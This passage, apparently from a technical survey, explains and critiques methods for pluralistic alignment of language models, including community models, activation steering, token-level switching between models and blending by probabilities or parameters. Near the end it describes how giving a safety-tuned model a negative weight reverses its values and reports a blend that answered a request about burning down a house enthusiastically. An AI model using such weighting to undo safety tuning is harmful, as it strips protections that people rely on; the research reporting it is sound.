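With a separate model for each community, developers should be able to fix an omission by adding a model, without retraining anything else. To test this, the researchers trained one model on descriptions of Asian cultural norms and another on African ones. They added each separately to the original six and repeated the GlobalOpinionQA task. The Asian model reduced the average distance for Japan and India by 5.2%, and the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for other countries stayed about the same.

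This supports the basic claim, though the improvements are small. Distances for Japan, India and Nigeria were around 0.3, so a 5–7% reduction is about 0.02. A continent is also a very crude community, so a model of "Asian culture" might move predictions for Japan in the right direction and still represent no group of Japanese people well.

Adding models for five continents at once raised ChatGPT's coverage of values from 29% to 38% and reduced its distance from national polls from 0.316 to 0.300. But its error on the American groups in OpinionQA rose from 0.35 to 0.47. The error may have risen because a larger pool gives the general model more unsuitable comments to choose from.

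Still, some omissions can be fixed only by adding a model because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, changing the weights cannot recover a view that no component model expresses. In the case of the woman at the bedside, reweighting six American political models would not guarantee that the answer includes either community's beliefs about life support.

### Health questions reversed much of the result

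*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same six community models on health. Its benchmark has 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, drawn from existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas, on subjects such as vaccination, organ donation and end-of-life care. One item asks whether to give a dying grandmother drugs that would end her pain and her life, when the family agrees that this is best.

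The experiments used eight general models, from Llama-2-7B to ChatGPT. The table shows average results for the preference-tuned versions of these models. Higher is better in the first three columns, and lower is better in the last two.

| | Listed values covered | Judging values | Predicting a group's answer | Distance on moral dilemmas | Distance on polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 26.1% | 50.7% | 52.8% | 0.311 | 0.374 |
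| Added instruction | 30.5% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 0.255 | 0.367 |
| Routed to one community model | 22.8% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 0.341 | 0.456 |
| Full method | 20.1% | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.220 | 0.324 |

The advantage over prompting did not hold for Overton or steerable answers. With all eight general models, a single sentence asking for diverse values produced better coverage than the full method. In both steering tasks, the general model did worse on average when it consulted the community models. Choosing after reading also lost almost all of its advantage over routing, leading by less than one point.

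Averaging worked better. The full method came closer to the target than the unaided model in 15 of 16 comparisons, and closer than the added instruction did in ten. But base models, which had not been through preference tuning, were a simpler way to get realistic distributions. Without any help, they averaged 0.172 on the dilemmas and 0.264 on the polls. Averaging over community models undoes only part of the overconfidence that tuning introduced.

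The researchers traced some of the poor coverage to the community models' comments. On a question about donating one's only kidney, the response from the general model with the added instruction mentioned unequal access to health care and religious beliefs, while the full method's response mostly advised consulting a doctor. None of the six community models' comments mentioned religion or personal autonomy, so the general model did not have those points to summarize.

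Summarizing the comments lost even more. The six comments together expressed about 48% of the listed values, while the final replies expressed 20% on average. Shetty and colleagues also found that a comment's position in the prompt affected whether the general model used it.

Perhaps the most damaging result for the idea of community models came when the researchers replaced them with untuned copies of Mistral. They gave the copies health-related roles, such as patient or community health worker, and had GPT-4o pick the most relevant ones for each situation. Six of these covered 44% of the values and ten covered 49%, about the same as the six tuned models. Tuning on community texts therefore added little coverage beyond what role descriptions could provide. This does not show that role-playing represents a community's members accurately, because the researchers did not ask them.

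The full method also scores lower partly because its replies are shorter. The program counts a value as covered if any one sentence expresses it, so an extra sentence can raise the score but never lower it. With ChatGPT, the full method produced about five sentences per reply, compared with nearly twelve with the added instruction. For six of the eight general models, the full method covered more values per sentence. This measure favors short replies, since the first few sentences tend to cover the most obvious values, but the result still means that the coverage scores exaggerate the difference.

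### Steering one model towards different values

Two later systems don't use community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) generates different views by having one model play several roles. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does so by changing the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

VISPA has a pool of 31 values, including tradition, justice, karma and fairness. A small model scores how relevant each one is to the question and selects six. An 8-billion-parameter model then writes one comment for each of the six. As in Modular Pluralism, a general model either summarizes the comments, chooses one or averages over them.

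To find out what a value looks like inside the model, the researchers collected pairs of texts that describe the same scenario, one expressing the value and one opposing it. At each of several middle layers, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the activations h. It calculates a score, w·h + b, and a higher score means that the text more clearly expresses the value. The list of numbers w therefore gives the direction in which to push the activations:

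new activations = h + λ (w / |w|)

The system uses the smallest push that makes the classifier confident enough. Since a push of size λ raises the score by λ|w|, the size follows directly:

λ = (required score − current score) / |w|

If the current score is −1, the required score is 2 and |w| is 2, then λ is 1.5. If a comment already expresses the value clearly, λ is 0.

Zheng and colleagues tested VISPA on VITAL and reused VITAL's published results, so VISPA can be compared with a simple instruction to be diverse, although they did not make that comparison themselves. VISPA covered more of the listed values than the instruction did with all seven general models that both papers tested. For five of them, the lead was less than four points, which is modest for a system that needed about 50 seconds per question on the researchers' hardware.

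They also tried two newer general models, Gemma-3-12B from Google and Qwen3-8B. In this table, "MP" is Modular Pluralism.

| | Gemma alone | Gemma with MP | Gemma with VISPA | Qwen alone | Qwen with MP | Qwen with VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed values covered | 32.4% | 19.7% | 37.8% | 23.0% | 25.6% | 38.2% |
| Judging values | 72.5% | 46.2% | 63.1% | 57.1% | 40.4% | 59.2% |
| Predicting a group's answer | 60.6% | 46.8% | 53.2% | 67.4% | 48.1% | 57.4% |
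| Distance on moral dilemmas | 0.282 | 0.218 | 0.259 | 0.251 | 0.218 | 0.167 |
| Distance on polls | 0.386 | 0.275 | 0.327 | 0.349 | 0.287 | 0.257 |

As in VITAL, averaging over comments brought both models closer to the target distributions, but Modular Pluralism made them much worse at steering. Even VISPA usually did worse at steering than the model alone. A general model that follows instructions well may gain nothing from reading a weaker model's comment before it answers. These models are still small, and the experiments do not show how a frontier model from 2026 would perform.

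The original results are also in some doubt. Zheng and colleagues reran Modular Pluralism with Llama-2-13B on 1,000-item samples from the original paper's datasets. Coverage was 22%, compared with 29% in the original paper, and the distance from target distributions was 0.56, about twice the original figures. Differences in set-up may explain these gaps, but sampling alone probably does not.

Modular Pluralism did better with human judges than on the automated coverage scores. In 100 comparisons on health situations, the judges preferred VISPA to the unaided model 84 times, but to Modular Pluralism only 65 times. This suggests that they found Modular Pluralism's replies more pluralistic than the unaided model's, while the coverage scores imply the opposite. The evidence is weak because there were only two judges.

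VISPA may be good at raising neglected considerations, but it does not represent communities. A comment steered towards tradition reflects a model's idea of tradition, which may differ from what members of a traditional community believe about ventilators. The selection step can also leave out a community's values. On VITAL's Overton situations, it included spirituality among its six values only 2.5% of the time. Choosing six values at random gave nearly the same average coverage as choosing relevant ones (34.7% against 36.7%), so coverage is a poor test of whether a system found the values that matter.

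### What a good score can hide

These tests compare only the averaged answer with the polls, and that average can be right even when every part of it is wrong, as in the earlier example of a model that reverses two equal groups with rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Modular Pluralism could make this mistake if a left-leaning comment led the general model to a right-leaning answer and vice versa. With equal weights, the result would not reveal the error. If the first group made up 70% of the population and the developer corrected the weights, the true total would be 0.62 but the model's would be 0.38. A system could therefore pass its test and then fail when given more accurate weights. Checking each dᵢ against its own community's answers would catch the error.

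A prediction can also be a small distance from a group's actual answers and still omit a view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only ten percentage points, but it leaves out an answer that one person in ten gave.

For Overton replies, the problem is that coverage measures only what is missing. A reply could mention every listed value and add several positions that nobody holds, and its score would not suffer. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity:

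coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views

validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

Suppose people support four positions on the ventilator: continue treatment, stop now, try for another week, or follow what the father said he wanted. A reply presents five positions, including three of these four. Its coverage is 75% (three of four) and its validity is 60% (three of five). If it added the missing position and nine invented ones, coverage would rise to 100% but validity would fall to 27% (four of fifteen). Paraphrases should count as one view, or a system could raise its validity by repeating a popular position in different words.

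Both measures need a list of views that people support, and that list again depends on whom the researchers ask. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found none that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism separately for countries or demographic groups. If the list comes from the general public, a reply could score well on both measures and still omit the view that the woman's own community considers most important.

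## Switching between models at each word

In Modular Pluralism, a general model rewrites the community models' views before the user sees them, and many of those views are lost in the rewriting. Switching avoids this step by having the specialist models write the answer themselves, in turns that can be as short as one token. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do this without further training. At every step, a program keeps whichever model's suggestion should lead to the best answer according to a target reward.

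### How Collab chooses a token

Collab needs a pool of specialist models, a reference model and something that supplies the target reward. This can be a reward model fitted to one user, a set of rules or a reward model that anyone can download. The developer doesn't need to know which rewards the specialists learned from, which companies often keep secret. Collab then repeats four steps:

1. Each model reads the question and the answer so far, and proposes ten likely tokens.
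2. For each token, the program estimates the target reward of the finished answer if the model that proposed it wrote the rest.
3. It subtracts a penalty for how far that model strays from the reference model.
4. It adds the token with the highest score to the answer, and every model continues from the longer text.

In symbols, the score of token z from model j is

score = Qⱼ(s, z) − α KL(πⱼ, πᵣ)

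Here s is the question plus the answer so far, and Qⱼ(s, z) is the average target reward if model j writes everything after z. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much model j's next-token probabilities, πⱼ, differ from the reference model's, πᵣ. The penalty's strength, α, was 1 in the experiments. If the reference model is evenly split between two tokens, a model that gives one of them 72% has a divergence of about 0.1. Raising that to 87% raises the divergence to about 0.3. All ten of a model's tokens get the same penalty, so it affects which model writes next but not which of that model's tokens is best.

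### The target reward decides whose advice appears

Suppose the reply to the woman at the bedside has reached the words "you could ask the doctors to". Model A, from the community that believes a life is not theirs to end, proposes "continue". Model B, from the other community, proposes "stop". The scores are:

A, "continue": 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

B, "stop": 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

The program writes "stop". Now the developer switches to a target reward trained on the first community's judgments. The penalties stay the same, because they depend only on the models, but the expected rewards change:

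A, "continue": 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

B, "stop": 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

The advice reverses, even though the models and the question stay the same. Collab takes the target reward as given, so it leaves open whose values that reward should reflect. Adding a community's model to the pool means the program will evaluate its words, but the target reward determines whether the program uses them.

The penalty also favors communities whose models are closer to the reference model. In the first calculation, A had the higher target reward and lost only because it was further from the reference model. If the reference model leans secular, like the models Zhang and colleagues tested, a traditional religious community's model will probably get its largest penalties where its advice is most distinctive.

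The choice of target also determines which kind of pluralism Collab can provide. A target that rewards covering several reasonable views would suit an Overton answer. One community's reward would suit a steerable answer, but the developer could use that community's model instead, unless the other models had useful knowledge to add. Collab is unsuitable for distributional pluralism because it always keeps the highest-scoring token, so it would give nearly the same answer every time, even if the population were split 60/40.

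### Looking ahead is expensive

A reward model scores finished answers, so Collab has to estimate how an unfinished one will turn out. If two models each propose ten tokens, there are 20 candidates at every step, and completing every candidate would take about 400,000 tokens for a 200-token answer. According to *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, Collab writes only a few tokens after each candidate before scoring it. This takes much less computation, but the reward model then scores fragments instead of finished answers.

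Frequent switching also causes practical problems. *TokenRouter* (2026) notes that existing software for running language models doesn't support it efficiently. When an answer needs a different model for its next token, that model is often still processing a batch of other requests. Models may also divide words into tokens differently, so switching mid-word can garble the word. The system in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), which alternates between a base model and its tuned version, avoids this by having one model finish each word.

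### What the theorem guarantees

Chakraborty and colleagues prove an upper bound on Δ, the difference between the target reward that the best possible model would earn and the reward that Collab earns:

Δ ≤ minⱼ [δⱼ + α KL(πⱼ, πᵣ)] + β KL(ρ*, ρᵣ)

Here δⱼ is the largest difference, over all ways of finishing the answer, between the target reward and the reward used to tune model j. The minimum is the smallest bracketed total across the models. The last term measures how far the best possible model's continuations, ρ*, are from the reference model's, ρᵣ, and β is a second penalty strength. Collab therefore comes close to the best possible model if some specialist was tuned on nearly the target reward and neither that specialist nor the best possible model is far from the reference model.

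The bound does not support the researchers' conclusion that Collab "will improve over the best-performing policy" in the pool, meaning the best single model. Suppose the best possible model earns 1 and the bound is 0.3. Collab then earns at least 0.7, but the best single model might earn 0.8. The bound would also stay the same if the developer removed every model except the one with the smallest bracket, so it can't show any benefit from having several.

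The bound is also too tight as stated. The proof uses δⱼ twice, first to compare the best possible model with model j and then to compare model j with Collab, but the theorem includes it only once. If δⱼ is 0.1, including it twice lowers the guarantee in this example from 0.7 to 0.6.

A different argument shows that, under ideal conditions, switching is guaranteed to earn at least as much reward on average as the best single model. The conditions are that the estimates are exact, there is no penalty, and each model writes only tokens that it proposes. Before each step, one model has the highest expected reward if it writes the rest. That expected reward is an average over the tokens the model might write next, so at least one of them must lead to a reward at least that high. Collab picks that token or a better one, so the expected reward never falls. In practice, the estimates are noisy,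 and picking the highest of 20 favors tokens whose reward is overestimated. The penalty also breaks the guarantee, as when B's 0.7 beat A's 0.8.

Beating the best single model requires planning for later switches, but Collab's score assumes there won't be any. In an example from *FusionRoute*, an answer has 30 tokens, and the target reward gives a point for each of the first ten that matches model A's choice and each of the last 20 that matches model B's. At the start, A alone would earn 10 points and B alone would earn 20. Collab therefore chooses B, keeps choosing it and ends with 20 points. Using A for the first ten tokens and B for the rest would have earned 30. Chakraborty and colleagues call their score a "crude proxy", since planning for every possible switch is infeasible.

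Scoring each token by what an ideal writer could do with it would not solve this, because the available models may be unable to continue as that writer would. *FusionRoute* proves that no switching rule based only on such scores can guarantee a near-best answer, even when some sequence of switches would produce one. With two models and 20 tokens, there can be 1,024 ways to write the first half that all score equally well, but only one that the models can continue into a good answer.

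### Seven tests with chat models

The experiments used pairs of open chat models with about 7 billion parameters. Four of the seven set-ups used questions and conversations from the Nectar dataset, and the other three used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Chakraborty and colleagues compared Collab with an earlier method that uses the target reward to guide each model on its own. They also compared it with a "best-of-N" method, which has the models write whole answers and keeps the one with the highest target reward. GPT-4 rated the answers to 300 prompts, and the table shows how often it rated Collab's answer at least as highly as the alternative.

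| Dataset | Models | Against the first model | Against the second model | Against best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | Zephyr-α, Starling | 70.78% | 67.41% | 68.54% |
| Nectar | Zephyr-α, Zephyr-β | 71.89% | 63.56% | 69.24% |
| Nectar | Zephyr-Qwen, Dolphin-Qwen | 69.38% | 55.10% | 61.22% |
| Nectar | Dolphin-Mistral, Starling | 60.00% | 65.00% | 66.32% |
| HH-RLHF | Zephyr-α, Starling | 57.14% | 58.69% | 50.00% |
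| HH-RLHF | Dolphin-Mistral, Starling | 64.28% | 61.05% | 73.75% |
| HH-RLHF | Zephyr-Qwen, Dolphin-Qwen | 59.42% | 71.92% | 65.00% |

Ties count in Collab's favor, so a rate above 50% doesn't prove that it was better. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, Collab would score 60% despite winning only as often as the other method. Where the rate was 50.00%, best-of-N won half of the comparisons and Collab won at most half. The rates around 70% are stronger evidence that Collab was better.

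Collab also raised the average target reward by a factor of up to 1.56. This factor is hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 1 and 1.56 are as far apart as 11 and 11.56, but the ratio of the second pair is only 1.05.

Switching worked better between diverse models than between similar ones, and adding more diverse models raised the reward further. It isn't clear how different the models need to be, since Collab had some of its highest win-or-tie rates in a set-up that paired two versions of Zephyr.

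These models differed in skills and style, but they did not represent communities with conflicting moral values. In one of the paper's examples, each model alone answers that 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 is −10, and Collab correctly answers 0. A reward model can score the better answer to that question higher without favoring any community's values, but it can't do that in the ventilator case.

The paper comes closest to a conflict of values in an example that pairs a helpful model with a harmless one. A user asks whether taking the hallucinogen DMT with a shaman is legal in the United States. The helpful model's answer mentions retreats in South America, while the harmless model's answer warns that DMT is illegal and suggests therapy or meditation. Collab's answer warns of arrest, states that there are no legal options, and leaves out the retreats. The claim that there are no legal options is wrong,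 because in 2006 the Supreme Court sided with a church whose members drink a tea containing DMT.

### Retests against single specialists

The *FusionRoute* experiments included Collab as a baseline and used specialist models for mathematics, coding and following instructions. The table gives average accuracy over five tests. The last row, calculated from the specialists' separate scores, is the accuracy of a perfect router that sends each test to the specialist that did best on it.

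| | Llama-3 models (8 billion parameters) | Gemma-2 models (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Best whole answer, picked by a reward model | 46.6% | 40.8% |
| Collab | 50.2% | 36.0% |
| FusionRoute | 56.6% | 42.6% |
| Each test sent to its best specialist | 58.2% | 44.6% |

Collab did worse than the best single specialist with both families of models. This is consistent with its gains in target reward, because these tests measured correct answers, and a general reward model may score math and code inaccurately. But it shows that choosing each token to raise a target reward can make answers worse. The last row assumes a router that always picks the best specialist, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from choosing the right model for each question, without switching models within an answer.

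*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also casts some doubt on controlled decoding, the single-model technique that Collab builds on. It reports that the technique gave no meaningful improvement with Llama3-8B-Instruct, and that answers quickly got worse as the reward gained influence. A different reward model and twice as much training data didn't help.

### Tests with conflicting values

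Later work has tested values and opinions that conflict, though with one model writing the text and others scoring it. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) replaces a fixed target with a rule that protects whichever value is doing worst. The model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, and trained predictors estimate how well a finished response that starts with each block would serve each value. The program then shifts weight towards the values that are doing badly and keeps the block with the highest weighted total. Suppose one block scores 0.9 for autonomy and 0.3 for the right to life, and another scores 0.5 for both. Equal weights favor the first block, 0.6 to 0.5, but if all the weight moves to the right to life, the second block wins, 0.5 to 0.3.

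The researchers tested this with up to ten values, including those two. The rule consistently served the worst-off value better than equal weights did, but both methods did worse as the number of values grew. In a test with only helpfulness and harmlessness, the gain was small. GPT-4o scored each answer on both, and the lower of its two scores beat the untuned model's 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. Writing 100 tokens took 3.28 seconds, about ten times as long as ordinary generation. In the test with ten values, another model judged how well the answers served each value, so the results don't show whether people who hold those values would agree.

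Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, start from the written opinions of people who disagree. They give each person's opinion to a copy of a language model, and treat a token as good for that person if their copy assigns it a high probability. They try to maximize the score of the least satisfied person. They argue that choosing one token at a time encourages hedging, because a vague word is the safest choice when every definite word displeases someone. Searching several tokens ahead can find a sentence that starts controversially but becomes acceptable, such as "stop the treatment if that is what he said he wanted".

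The main measure is the perplexity of the finished statement for the least satisfied person's copy. A perplexity of 3 means that the copy gave the tokens a geometric average probability of about one in three, so lower is better. The main test covered three topics, including whether this is a golden age of democracy, and a further test covered five. For the last column, GPT-4.1 ranked the statements from six methods on each person's behalf. The column shows the average of the worst ranks, so lower is again better.

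| | Main test | Further test, scored by the model that wrote the statements | Further test, scored by another model | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the four best partial statements | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Looking a few tokens ahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of four (main test) or five whole statements | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 whole statements | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |

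Token-level search performed best by a wide margin in the main test, where the same model wrote the statements, simulated the people and scored the results. In the further test, picking the best of 50 whole statements did slightly better than token-level search on the writing model's own score and clearly better on the other two measures. The search may have exploited quirks of the model that guided it.

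A token's likelihood is also not a reliable measure of what a person thinks. Blair and Larson compared it with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found a positive correlation, which they call "still somewhat low". They did not ask people to rate the new statements.

Other methods leave the choice of values to the user. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), several reward models guide each token, and the user sets how much each one counts. This suits someone who is asking for herself and knows her priorities, but it doesn't settle what to write for a group whose members want different weights. Protecting the least satisfied person avoids setting weights, but it is only one of the rules that voting theory offers, and it ignores how many people are satisfied. If 40 people are happy with a statement and one objects, the statement is judged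 only by the objector's score.

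## Blending several models into one

Blending lets every specialist model influence every word, whereas taking turns draws each word from a single specialist. Of the two ways to blend, combining the specialists' probabilities has stronger theoretical support than averaging their parameters. Under certain conditions, multiplying the probabilities gives exactly the model that preference tuning would have produced from a weighted sum of the specialists' rewards.

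### Why multiplying probabilities works

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call this method multi-objective decoding. It starts from the formula for a tuned model. If specialist i learned from reward rᵢ, its probability of giving a whole answer y is

πᵢ(y) = πᵣ(y) × e^(rᵢ(y) / β) / Zᵢ

As before, πᵣ is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Zᵢ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a developer wants a model tuned to the combined reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where the weights add up to one. Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

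π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ = πᵣ^(w₁ + w₂) × e^((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β) / (Z₁^w₁ × Z₂^w₂)

Since the weights add up to one, the first factor is just the reference model. The constants are the same for every answer, so they drop out when the developer rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This leaves

blend(y) ∝ πᵣ(y) × e^((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β)

which is the formula for a model tuned to the combined reward. Nobody has to train that model, and the developer doesn't need to see the rewards. The same steps work for any number of specialists. The result is a geometric mixture, meaning a weighted product of probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

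This example adapts one from Shi and colleagues to the ventilator question. The two communities want opposite things, but both see some value in trying another week of treatment. The reference model gives all four answers equal probability, β is 0.5 and the weights are equal.

| | Continue | Stop | Try another week | Ask the ethics committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, first community | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
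| Reward, second community | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First specialist | 65.7% | 1.2% | 24.2% | 8.9% |
| Second specialist | 1.2% | 65.7% | 24.2% | 8.9% |
| Blend | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |

The blend favors another week, which is each specialist's second choice. This compromise is possible only because the penalty kept some probability on answers other than each specialist's favorite. Without the penalty, the first specialist would always answer "continue" and the second "stop", so their probabilities would not show whether the communities could both accept another week or the ethics committee. Shi and colleagues prove that no method of combining specialists trained without the penalty can reliably find the best answer.

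Blending also requires that a compromise exist. If neither community valued another week, their rewards would be exact opposites and would cancel, so the blend would be the reference model without either community's tuning.

The derivation depends on three assumptions. The specialists must share a reference model, or the product will mix their reference models too. They must also have been trained with the same penalty strength, β. If one specialist's β is half the other's, its reward counts twice as much, so equal weights give it two-thirds of the influence. Finally, each specialist must have reached the best possible result for its reward, which real training only approximates.

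Finally, the developer must know the weights, which mean little unless the rewards are on comparable scales. If one community's scores range from 0 to 10 and the other's from 0 to 1, equal weights let the first community dominate. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that puts each reward model's scores on a common scale before applying the weights.

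### Whole answers and single words

The formula applies to whole answers, and rescaling it exactly would require summing over every possible answer. Multi-objective decoding therefore multiplies the specialists' probabilities for the next token, adds the token with the highest product to the answer, and repeats. This approximation can go wrong when the specialists disagree about what comes later.

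Suppose both specialists start with "you should" 60% of the time and otherwise write "ask what he would have wanted". After "you should", the first specialist writes "continue" 90% of the time, and the second writes "stop" 90% of the time. With equal weights, the products for whole answers are:

"you should continue": √(0.54 × 0.06) = 0.18

"you should stop": √(0.06 × 0.54) = 0.18

"ask what he would have wanted": √(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.40

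Asking about his wishes clearly wins. But the token-by-token version compares only the openings, so it chooses "you should" by 0.6 to 0.4 and then reaches an exact tie between continuing and stopping. It doesn't account for the specialists agreeing after one opening and disagreeing after the other. If they agreed equally well after every opening, the two versions would match, so the approximation is likely to be worst where values contradict each other.

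Blending works fairly well for less contentious preferences. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, blended a reference model with a single tuned model, which is equivalent to changing the penalty β after training. On summaries of Reddit posts, the blends performed about as well as models retrained with each penalty. In some of their examples, setting the tuned model's weight far above one made the text incoherent. A developer could use this method to adjust how strongly a community model follows its community.

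The most direct test is in *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which tuned small Qwen3 models on separate rewards, blended them token by token, and compared the blends with models trained on the combined rewards. In one test, the rewards were for solving math problems correctly and for controlling answer length. The blends came within 1.3 percentage points of the jointly trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average answer length. The best single-reward model was off by up to ten points or 88 tokens.

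Other tests combined up to 16 of 20 automatically scored qualities, such as formality and varied vocabulary. The plain blend was too weak in these tests because the specialists' changes partly canceled each other out. After the researchers increased its strength by a calculated amount, the blend typically achieved 83–100% of the trained model's gain in reward.

A similar reward does not guarantee similar behavior. The blend was closer to the trained model than the reference model was in all 32 cases when the specialists learned by writing answers and receiving scores, but in only 13 of 32 when they learned from fixed pairs of answers through direct preference optimization.

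Hamidieh and colleagues also tried to imitate specialists that they had left out of the blend, which is relevant to communities that have no model of their own. Before blending, they checked how well the existing specialists' probabilities could predict the new reward. The imitation failed badly in only three of the 23 cases that passed this check, compared with 15 of the 27 that did not pass. A developer could use the same check to decide whether a community needs its own model, but would need a reward based on the community's judgments.

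### Averaging parameters

Running every specialist for every token takes a lot of computation. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) avoid this by tuning copies of one starting model on different rewards, then taking a weighted average of each parameter across the copies. The resulting network takes no more computation to run than any one specialist. The developer can choose the averaging weights by using the user's stated priorities or by trying several mixtures on test questions.

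Blending models by averaging their parameters relies on a finding that has no full theoretical explanation. When networks start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it, the averaged network usually scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Networks trained from scratch do not have this property. There is no general reason why averaging parameters should average behavior, because a network multiplies and transforms its parameters in many layers.

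Averaging can fail even when two adapters behave identically. In the earlier formula, an adapter adds the correction B × A × h, where h is the input. If one adapter has A = 2 and B = 2, and another has A = −2 and B = −2, both corrections multiply the input by 4. But averaging their parameters gives A = 0 and B = 0, so the correction disappears. Shi and colleagues make the same point about attention, the part of a network that relates words to one another. Flipping the signs of two of its weight matrices doesn't change what the network does, but it ruins the average of the original and flipped versions.

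A shared starting point makes such extreme cases unlikely. If the specialists differ only in a final layer that is a matrix multiplication, averaging their parameters is equivalent to multi-objective decoding. But Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases no average of the specialists' parameters produces the best model for a combined reward.

Rame and colleagues tested their method with LLaMA-7B on summaries, technical questions, movie reviews and a chat assistant. For summaries, one reward model gave higher scores for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. The researchers compared the averaged networks with models trained separately on each weighting of the two rewards, measuring how far each set fell short of the ideal trade-off. Averaging needed only two training runs and performed similarly, doing slightly worse on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340, where lower is better)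 and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186).

The chat assistant's reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate, so they did not represent opposing values. The conflict was clearer in a test of locating objects in pictures, where tuning a network for small objects made it worse at finding large ones. Averaging the networks tuned for small, medium and large objects with equal weights returned performance to about its level before tuning, much as opposite rewards cancel in the ventilator example.

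### Multiplying probabilities against averaging parameters

Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding with parameter averaging in several experiments. One combined two versions of Llama-2-7B, one tuned to write good summaries and the other to write faithful ones. Another combined three versions of the same model, tuned to be helpful, harmless or funny. A third used versions of Alpaca-7B tuned for better or safer answers. Multiplying the models' probabilities generally gave better trade-offs than averaging their parameters. When helpfulness, harmlessness and humor had equal weight, the total reward was 12.8% higher than with averaging, though this percentage is as hard to interpret as Collab's gains in reward.

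Training a new model for each weighting was still sometimes better. It gave a better balance between harmlessness and humor, and a slightly better one between helpfulness and safety.

In the safety experiment, the researchers also tested a preference opposed to what a specialist had learned by giving the safety specialist a negative weight, which moved the blend away from whatever that specialist favored. With weights of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for safety, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. When a user asked how to burn down their parents' house, this blend answered enthusiastically, while the network with averaged parameters just repeated the word "Start".

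Negative weights are therefore a risk for community models. Anyone who can run a model and set the weights could make it express the opposite of the community's values without any training.

The last experiment combined three models from the Tülu family, one tuned for coding, one for safety and one for general quality. The coding model has 7 billion parameters and the others have 13 billion, so they don't share a reference model and the derivation doesn't strictly apply. The weights are listed in the order coding, safety, general. Lower toxicity is better.

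| | Reasoning | Math | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Blend, 33/33/34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Blend, 57/10/33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 | 35.4 |
| Blend, 75/10/15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

All three blends were better at reasoning than any single model. But the blend with nearly equal weights was worse at coding than all three of its components, so blending can weaken an ability that every component has. The paper highlights improvements of 7.9–33.3% for the last blend, but these are relative to the coding model. On math, that blend did worse than either of the other two.

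### Six traits and eight simulated users

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) average model parameters to match individual users' preferences. They tuned six specialist models from Tulu-7B, one for each trait in three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences. A simulated user picks one trait from each pair, giving eight possible combinations, and the system averages the three matching specialists with equal weights.

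The main advantage is that the number of specialists grows much more slowly than the number of combinations they can serve. With ten pairs of traits, 20 specialists could serve 1,024 combinations. To test this, the researchers added sassy and sarcastic styles, which required two more specialists. GPT-4 preferred the averaged networks 59.06% of the time to a single model retrained on all 16 resulting combinations.

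Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, argue that fixed weights can wash out a trait. In a humorous, harmless and non-technical poem, for example, two of the three specialists have no reason to be funny. Their system, Mixture of Preference Experts (MoPE), keeps the specialists separate and changes the weights at every token:

P(next token) = α₁π₁ + α₂π₂ + α₃π₃

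MoPE uses a small control model with 160 million parameters to set the weights α, which add up to one. The control model takes as input the request, the answer so far and a description of what the user wants. MoPE adds probabilities to produce a linear mixture, whereas multi-objective decoding multiplies them. MoPE needs the specialists' token probabilities but not their parameters.

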